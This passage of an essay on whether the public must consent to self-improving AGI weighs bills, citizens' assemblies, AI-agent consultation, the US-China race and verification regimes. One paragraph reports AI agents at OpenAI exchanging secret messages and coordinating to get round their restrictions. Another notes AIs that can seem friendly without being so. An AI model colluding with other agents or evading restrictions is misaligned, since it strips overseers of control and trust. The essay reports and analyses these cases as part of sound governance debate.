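The bill is unlikely to pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back it but left room for narrower measures on national security. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. There are exceptions, such as the Abortion Act of 1967, but the government made time for that bill. In *Superintelligent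 AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, says that more than 70 parliamentarians publicly urged the prime minister to adopt Sobel's bill.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

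Descriptions of the American bill differ on whether it bans AI that only matches human performance, which matters for self-improving AGI. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A self-improving AGI starts at about human level, so the first definition would ban it from the outset, while the second might allow it until it had improved itself. However, Casar said in the press release that the bill would immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans.

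In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office, Bernie Sanders said that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future". But the bill's summary does not include a public vote. Congress would impose the ban, and a department advised by experts would enforce it. Although the ban is called "permanent", a later Congress could repeal it without asking the public.

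An Act of either legislature could stop a company in its country from building AGI, which is the power that public consent requires. Legislation costs little, because the legislators are already at work, and it can be very fast. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. But a majority of legislators may not represent a majority of citizens. In 2024 Labour won 63% of the seats in the House of Commons with about 34% of the votes. A government with such a majority could ban or permit AGI without showing that most people agreed.

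### Politicians and people picked by lot

In the thread under *Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 LessWrong post, a commenter suggested turning to elected representatives. The post's author expected them to be good persuaders who knew no more than their voters. The commenter replied that a small group of politicians would at least be easier to educate "and/or bribe", and the author agreed.

The author is probably right about who wins elections, but representatives can make a better decision than voters without being cleverer, because they are paid to spend time on it. They can question the builders, hire advisers and read evidence for months. They also have more reason to study the question, because one vote among 650 MPs is far more likely to settle the result than one among tens of millions. The councillors of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were ordinary local politicians, and they handled genetic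 research sensibly by having a lay board study it before they decided.

The remark about bribery is harder to answer. A company can lobby 650 people much more easily than it can lobby a country.

Choosing people by lot avoids the author's objection, since nobody can campaign for a place. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then pick from the people who accept so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Those who accept may still be unusual, for instance in having more free time.

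The size of a randomly chosen group matters if the result is close. Suppose 55% of a country opposes building AGI and the rest favour it. A random group of 100 people would have about a 13% chance of containing a majority in favour, while a group of 1,000 would have a chance below 0.1%. A world assembly of 100 would have about four Americans, and each member would represent 82 million people.

Assemblies also normally lack the power to stop anything. France's climate convention of 150 citizens met from October 2019 to June 2020 and cost more than €5 million. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others. Assemblies have no members or voters of their own who can punish a government for ignoring them, as parties, unions and campaign groups do. In Switzerland, organised opponents of genetic engineering forced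 a national vote.

Ireland used a better arrangement for abortion, in which a citizens' assembly informed the debate before voters were asked for their consent in a referendum. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the issue and recommended ending the near-total ban in the constitution. The government held the referendum in May 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to end the ban.

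Without the referendum, an assembly measures something closer to hypothetical consent. After months of evidence, its members know more than other citizens, so their verdict is an estimate of what the public would decide under better conditions. It is a far better estimate than anyone could get from Yudkowsky's AI before it is built, because real people have gone through the process. But Dworkin's objection still applies, because citizens who were not picked have not agreed to anything. They may also think the members were misled.

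### What an assembly should decide

Assemblies are much better suited to questions about what a society values, and how much risk it will accept in pursuit of it, than to other parts of the decision. No profession has special authority over these questions, and discussing them slowly does no harm. An assembly could say, for example, that it would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction for a good prospect of curing most diseases, or that it would accept none.

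Citizens' assemblies are badly suited to working out why an AI has misbehaved. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged secret messages and worked together to get round their restrictions, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Engineers had to find out quickly how this had happened, which a hundred laypeople meeting at weekends could not have done. Giving the laypeople the technical details might also have spread knowledge of how to get round the restrictions.

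An assembly could still decide in advance which incidents should halt training and what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials could act at once within those limits. Afterwards, the same assembly or a new one could judge whether the officials had kept to the limits. This review would work if someone had caught an escaped swarm of agents, but not after human extinction.

This division of labour still leaves a lot of power with whoever chooses the experts. The assembly should therefore have a say in that choice and hear from experts who disagree with the official estimate of the risk.

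Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, applies a similar division to the written principles, or constitutions, that companies use to train their models. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. A federal AI centre would assess the candidates but not choose among them. Companies that wanted government contracts would have to use one of the three, though a company could ignore the council by giving up those contracts. The council would decide how a model should behave, but it would not decide whether anyone should build a self-improving one.

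### A billion people and a chatbot

AI makes it possible to consult far more people than an assembly can hold. Hélène Landemore, the theorist who defends the reasoning of large groups, set out a plan for this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). She would prefer a long process held in person but fears there may be too little time, so she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

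In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models from several companies would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, and could report regions' views separately where they disagreed. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitating. In the third, every country would hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Each later tier could correct the one before it, and if time ran out, the world would at least have a draft.

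Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered might be unrepresentative and that the models might distort their answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She also accepts that no court could enforce the constitution, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

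ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Gemini has more than 900 million, but together they would reach only about 35% of humanity even if nobody used more than one of them. People who avoid AI because they distrust it would be missing, and they are the people most likely to say no. The companies would also be asking the public about their own business through products that have proved very good at changing people's minds. The first tier might be a fair way to learn what users hope for, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to build AGI.

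Another approach gives each person an AI representative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that interview someone and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, using simulated people in place of real ones. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. A government that used such agents to consult people about AGI might therefore find a consensus among the agents that did not exist among the public.

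To force some disagreement, the researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. In 5,947 discussions, simulated people got a result closer to their own wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more than those built on four rival models. In an election, every ballot counts the same, regardless of how much the voter says or which company's product they prefer.

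Anthis and colleagues also tested the method on 746 real people. Most of them preferred joining the discussion themselves to having an agent take part for them, even though all the other speakers were AI agents. They preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify human input and advise against using them to replace it.

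### What the companies have tried

AI companies have run several consultations, with small effects on their decisions. In 2023 Anthropic collected principles from about 1,000 Americans, removed duplicates, reworded some and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. But a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, which showed how many people it could reach.

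OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme of 2023 paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public opinion on how AI should behave. OpenAI kept the final say on everything. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never grew to match the company's reach.

Of the three companies, Meta has organised the largest group discussions. Its 2022 forum brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and its 2023 and 2024 forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000. Participants discussed, for example, whether chatbots should be open with users and how long companies should keep their data. The results informed Meta's policies but did not bind the company.

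None of these companies asked whether it should build self-improving AGI. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels offer a way to measure how far short they fell. The levels are modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and rank decisions by how much power an organisation has handed over. The last column applies them to AGI.

| Level | How the decision works | Could the public stop AGI? |
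|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone | No |
| 1 | The company asks when it likes and may ignore the answer | No |
| 2 | The public's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under set rules | Only if the company lets it |
| 3 | The public's decision binds the company, which chooses whether to ask | Only if the company asks |
| 4 | An agreed event automatically triggers a binding decision | Yes, if the event comes before AGI |
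| 5 | The public also controls when and how such decisions happen | Yes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's exercise and Meta's AI forums at level 1. Public consent to AGI needs at least level 4. A company at level 3 could let the public make binding decisions about how its chatbot should behave for years without ever asking about AGI. At level 4, it would have to agree beforehand that, for example, no model may design its successor until the public has voted. Meta has reached this level on a much smaller matter. Its Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, but nobody chose the board to represent the public.

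Ovadya and colleagues warn that even at a high level, an organisation may bind itself to a poor decision if the participants were badly informed or unrepresentative. They take no position on which decisions belong to the public, but they say the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision places burdens on outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large. Few decisions, if any, fit this description better than building self-improving AGI.

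### Sixteen months

Most of these procedures are slow by the industry's standards. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is close to the point where AI can improve itself, so a vote would have to be held before then, within sixteen months of November 2026.

| Procedure | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---:|
| Austrian referendum on nuclear power | June to November 1978 | 5 months |
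| French climate convention | October 2019 to June 2020 | 9 months |
| Irish assembly and referendum on abortion | November 2016 to May 2018 | 18 months |

An Irish-style process that began in November 2026 would end in May 2028, two months too late. A global one would take longer. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The assembly planned to begin discussing AI in early 2026, so preparation alone would take well over a year.

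OpenAI chose its March 2028 target itself and may miss it, and the typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI decades later. If the law forbids self-improving AGI until the public agrees, a slow procedure only delays the builders, but without such a law they can finish before an assembly reaches a decision.

A legislature could solve this by passing a temporary ban quickly and asking the public afterwards. If Bostrom is right about the benefits of AGI, though, people would die because of the delay. On his figures, an 18-month delay to an AGI that would have ended all deaths would result in 93 million deaths. A narrow ban might lead to far fewer. It could cover only automated AI research, one of the steps that ControlAI's draft would outlaw, and let researchers keep using AI to work on diseases while the assembly met.

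## What if the public refuses and someone builds it anyway?

If the voters of one country refuse self-improving AGI, companies elsewhere can still build it. The voters then face much the same danger and lose any influence over the builders. According to the race objection, a country that obeys its voters' refusal may only leave the technology to a country that does not consult its public.

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down," but he opposed a complete ban (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, a Turkish account of the interview, reports that he did so because a ban would deprive people of new medicines and because authoritarian countries such as China would build the technology anyway. He called competition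 with these countries the hardest dilemma and proposed selling them no chips and stopping them from stealing American technology.

He wanted outside evaluators in every AI company instead of a ban. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that he compared them to food inspectors and said the pace the evaluators could keep up with might help set a speed limit. He preferred joint oversight by several elected governments because he thought a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.

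That coalition would leave out China, so the race would continue even if the coalition worked perfectly. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. They can do both only while their lead lasts, and it may be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

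### What a lone refusal achieves

A Chinese company would need six months to reach the point where the Americans stopped. It would then still have to reach superintelligence, with no new American models to learn from. An American refusal alone might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months, or by less if the Chinese company was already working on different ideas.

Whether refusing makes people safer depends on how likely the rival is to build AGI. Suppose an American AGI would carry a 10% risk of extinction and a Chinese one 15%, and that whoever finishes first prevents the other from building. If Americans refuse, the risk is 15% multiplied by the chance that China builds it, so refusing reduces the risk if that chance is below two-thirds. If China is certain to build it, refusing raises the risk from 10% to 15%.

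The 10% figure is generous to the Americans, because a company in a race has less time for safety work. If haste raised the American risk to 15% as well, refusing could not increase the risk of extinction. The case for racing would then depend on what the winner would do with an AGI it controlled. This is a serious concern, since a dictatorship with such a system might last forever, but it is separate from extinction, and people who raise the race objection often switch between the two concerns.

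Believing this objection also helps make it true. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race because it would happen without him. Chinese officials can say the same about America, and each side can then cite the other's progress as proof that it was right.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard models of this situation. The scores in the table show how much America would like each outcome. China's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

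| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| America races and China holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| America holds back and China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing, whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a country sure that its rival would hold back would still race to take advantage.

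In the stag hunt, America prefers to hold back if China does, and races only out of fear that China will. If China holds back with probability p, America scores 4p on average by holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) by racing, so it should hold back if p is more than two-thirds.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt. The name comes from a parable by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. In AI, the stag is progress slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gets by racing.

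The race to build AGI can be described as two races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding regulation mainly by saying that China would win, so ending the international race would remove their best excuse. But the race between companies can end without the companies trusting each other. Congress could forbid all of them to build AGI and courts could punish any that disobeyed, whereas no court can enforce such a ban on the United States or China.

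### Would leaders rather hold back?

The race is a stag hunt only if each government prefers joint restraint to winning alone. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 1, sole control of a superintelligence at 1.5 and extinction at 0. If racing alone carries a risk x of extinction, it is worth 1.5(1 − x), so the government prefers joint restraint only if x is above about 33%. A government that valued sole control at 1.1 would prefer restraint at any risk above about 9%. At the risks Amodei has discussed, roughly 10% to 25%, the first government would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back, while the second would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

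Which game the governments are playing therefore depends on what their leaders believe about the danger. Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the technology was "almost completely good", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). If he means it, he probably sees something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If either government sees a prisoner's dilemma, better information about its rival will not make it hold back.

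Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone is playing neither game. They think extinction would be just as bad whether a Chinese or an American system caused it, so they see nothing to lose by holding back alone instead of racing. Trust matters most to people between these extremes, who fear both the technology and a rival that controls it.

Mutual restraint is also less likely when there are more developers. If a company has nine rivals and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do is only 63%, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the table. An agreement is easier to reach while two countries do most of the advanced work.

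### A witness both sides would believe

Landemore and Tang think competing companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way for each side to check what the others are doing, and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by a company, who judge it by the company's own risk thresholds, cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a foreign government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

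An assembly would have the advantage of independence, since it would have no product to sell or army to strengthen. But a random group of 100 people from around the world would include about 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government might not trust such a group, and the Chinese members might not feel safe accusing their own government of cheating. The members would also need engineers to explain the evidence, so each government would have to trust the engineers too.

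Scher and colleagues offer a simpler solution, in which the United States and China each verify the agreement for themselves. A government that distrusts every outsider may still believe its own inspectors and spies. An assembly would be more useful for deciding how fast AI should advance, because that depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Smaller countries without spies of their own might also value the assembly's reports.

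### What enforcing a refusal would involve

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dismissed regulation by Congress when it was called the Singularity Institute. They now want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until people can build superintelligence safely.

They measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations on the computer, called FLOP. The agreement would set the following rules.

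| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Keeping more chips together than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify | Prohibited |
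| Using existing AI | Allowed |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models like it, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach the prohibited level but about two weeks to reach the monitored level. The limit on chips therefore protects well against a secret attempt to train a very large model, but poorly against unapproved smaller projects.

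A limit on computing also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a model at the limit could do what would take eight times as much computing today. The agreement therefore restricts research as well. But research is harder for inspectors to find than a warehouse of chips, and some of it needs only a few machines.

The coalition would start by locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to large groups of chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is used. The inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one, which may be difficult because much modern training consists of a model producing answers and learning from the ones that score well. For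 long periods, this looks like ordinary use.

To find hidden projects, the coalition would combine company reports, intelligence, records of electricity use, inspections at suspicious sites and tips from whistleblowers. If each of these five methods had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. But a government hiding a project could falsify the electricity records, delay the inspectors and frighten the whistleblowers, so the real chance might be much lower.

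A country can break a ban in secret if nobody checks for violations. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

Penalties can make up for some distrust. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains one point by racing while its rival holds back. A penalty worth three points would remove the temptation if the chance of detection were above one-third. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions for countries that resist joining. But sanctions probably wouldn't deter a government that expected to control a superintelligence before they took effect, so inspectors would have to find the project early.

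Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, sacrifice America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and warn that delay will make verification harder if chips spread to more places.

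### Talks without a speed limit

Many people in the AI industry want governments to help it slow down. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Landemore and Tang report that when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later asked workers at these companies to consider leaving.

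Trump has refused to slow AI development. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In November he told the Pacific summit that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology.

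Trump's government is nevertheless talking to China. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about machines that surpass humans.

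US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

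A rule about who orders an attack does not slow the training of any model, which may be why China and the United States could agree on it. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the side that had the accident reports it. None of these measures would let China check whether an American company was building self-improving AGI, or let the United States check on a Chinese one.

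Meanwhile the competition has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. A day earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Chip restrictions may lengthen that lead and give the Americans more time to be careful, as Amodei hopes. They also give China a reason to think that America wants to win the race, which makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate in a stag hunt.

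The American elections of November 2026 may change some of this. Bernie Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Such a law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The statistician Will Fithian proposed that America immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate an international halt with China, which would give society time to deliberate. The United States would take the risk of stopping before it knew whether China would follow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

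### Does the objection defeat the claim to be asked?

The race objection gives people a reason to vote for AGI, but it doesn't justify building AGI without asking them. Voters can understand that China might build it, and in the Fox News poll most preferred careful development even when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China. If builders think a rival's system would be more dangerous than their own, they can say so in a campaign.

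The possibility that someone else will build it doesn't excuse the builders from needing consent either. In Smith's example, the man who fires a revolver at a sleeper can't defend himself by saying that someone else was about to do the same. He might have a defence if his shot made the sleeper safer. The builders similarly claim that building it themselves makes the public safer, but with the risks assumed earlier, this is true only if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of finishing. A company that profits from racing should not be the only judge of that chance.

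But the objection does show that a national refusal may fail to protect the people who voted for it. Americans can stop only American projects, so their refusal will work as intended only if other countries refuse too.

Voters could approve a ban that takes effect only once China accepts the same ban and each country can inspect the other. This would address the fear of holding back alone, but it could also let each country wait for the other. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have signed it but not ratified it. A pause that lapses unless the other country joins would avoid some of this delay, but the country that paused first could lose part of a six-month lead.

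An international agreement would also raise the question of whose consent it represents. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead at first, through an executive council that could later admit other countries. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. This lack of wider consent matters less for a ban than for permission to build. Under Estlund's argument, a public has more authority to forbid a danger than to impose it on people who refused, and the same difference applies between countries. On the majority-approval view, the two governments could halt self-improving AGI by themselves, but many more people would have to agree before they allowed anyone to build it.

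## What if the builders go ahead without asking?

Until a law forbids it, a company can build self-improving AGI without asking anyone. It can hide the project, or announce it and carry on whatever people say. The 2011 LessWrong post favored hiding the project, at least once the technology came close.

### The case for a low profile

According to *Self-improving AGI*, open talk did no harm in 2011 because outsiders took AGI for science fiction, and it even attracted recruits. The author expected trouble in a decade or more, once robots and simpler AI had made the idea believable and people learned that most possible AGIs would destroy humanity if the builders made a mistake. The author expected most people to reject the project even after a full explanation, and feared public outrage, "serious violence" and governments shutting down the research. Other countries might "blow a gasket" if an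 AGI came out of America. The author thought apathy would be easier to deal with than hostility, and did not want to lose the "element of surprise".

The author therefore recommended a "semi-covert international effort" whose members would pretend to be working on an AI of roughly human level. The author hoped for something like CERN. A project backed by many nations would look less like one country's weapon and could recruit researchers from everywhere. It could build a human-level AI first, earn trust through its benefits and only then move on to self-improvement.

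CERN is an odd model for a covert project, since its founding convention requires it to publish its results. Large projects also leak. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would reveal it that year.

One commenter answered that secrecy would make the AGI itself more dangerous. Almost all code contains mistakes, and more readers find more of them, which is why cryptographers assume that an unpublished system is insecure. Secret teams also can't warn one another. If three teams each discovered a different way an AI can seem friendly without being so, an open project could guard against all three, but each secret team would know about only one. And if people found out that the builders had lied about the AGI's power, they would have little reason to believe anything else the builders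 told them. The commenter also thought the post had already made its author a liability to any future project.

The author accepted the first two points and added that a leak would bring an "absolutely fatal" public backlash. This concession badly weakens the case for secrecy because, on the figures above, a secret project would have a 63% chance each year of provoking the reaction its founders wanted to avoid.

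Openness has dangers too. Other commenters pointed out that people who don't know what they are doing could copy and alter public code, and that a faulty AGI, unlike a faulty cipher, might leave nobody to repair it. The author similarly compared open AGI code to open work on biological weapons. These dangers are a reason to keep the code private, but not to hide the project's existence or lie about its aims.

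### Feeling that one has agreed

In an earlier exchange on the forum, one participant wrote that the builders must let people feel that they have given informed consent to the project and its timetable, and that anything else is morally wrong. Another suggested replacing "feel like they have given" with "give". The first participant changed only the tense, to "feel that they are giving", and admitted that the preference was more political than moral. The same participant compared the public to horses that should be allowed to approach "the trough of political participation", if only so that they don't trample anyone, but that need not be taught to drink.

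People can have this feeling without any power to stop the project, or because somebody deceived them. A patient who signs a form she believes covers a blood test feels she has consented, but she has not given the surgeon permission to remove a kidney. Likewise, if voters believed a self-improving AGI was a human-level AI, even 90% support would not be consent to what the builders were making. Following the author's advice to pretend would therefore undermine a real vote as well as replace one. Company consultations carry a milder form of the same risk, because people who have discussed how a chatbot should behave may feel they have had their say about AGI.

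### The most optimistic builder decides

Builders who act alone can do great harm even if they are honest and care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several people can act, the person who thinks best of the idea decides for everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a rich landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

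Suppose that an AGI project is in fact unsafe, and that each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one group goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is 10%, the probability for five groups is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The last column below shows the result if the groups voted and all obeyed the majority.

| Groups able to build | At least one goes ahead | A majority votes to go ahead |
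|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |

Like Condorcet's theorem, the figures assume that mistakes are independent. If all five groups relied on the same misleading safety test, both columns would show 10%. Self-interest increases the risk. If the hope of profit doubled each group's chance of wrongly judging the project safe, the chance of at least one of the five proceeding would rise to 67%.

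Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the groups share their evidence and reasoning. That may settle the disagreement, but some findings are too dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

A group can also correct for the curse by itself. Its choice makes a difference only if every other group has decided against the project, so it should estimate the project's value on the assumption that the others all thought less of it. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for the same reason, since the winner is often whoever overestimated the most. In one of the paper's models, a lone group should act if it estimates the project's value above zero. With four groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, where 1 is the size of a typical error, though a founder seems unlikely to do this calculation honestly about AGI.

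The remaining remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping one's opinion but letting others decide. A group could obey existing laws, accept a majority vote among the groups able to act, or imagine such a vote and follow the result it expects. American biologists did a version of this in 1974, when they suspended some recombinant DNA research until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February. Obeying national laws would not be enough for AGI, because the most optimistic country would then decide whether it gets built.

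A vote among the groups able to build AGI would also be biased towards building it, much like a vote among a panel of AI researchers, because groups that thought AGI too dangerous would not have acquired the means to build it. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open. Their model supports taking the decision away from any single builder, but does not by itself support giving that decision to the public.

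The curse works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If five bodies each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe AGI unsafe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would block it. A majority vote makes it less likely that an unsafe AGI is built or a safe one blocked, which supporters of majority approval can cite against requiring unanimous consent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies by citing the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, in 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that many outsiders would have voted for the leak.

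Building AGI without asking differs from Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers because a failure may be impossible to undo. Ellsberg also gave the public information it could use to judge its government, while a secret AGI project would withhold such information. An employee who exposed that project would also be acting alone, but with much better justification than the builders.

### Hidden from Congress but not from Stalin

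The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, testing one in July 1945, about three years after the project began. The United States held no public vote on it, and Congress funded it though only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. But the project had the approval of an elected president in wartime, which no AI company has for building AGI.

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the Manhattan Project as a warning in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The project's leaders hid it from Congress, which had a right to refuse it, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did.

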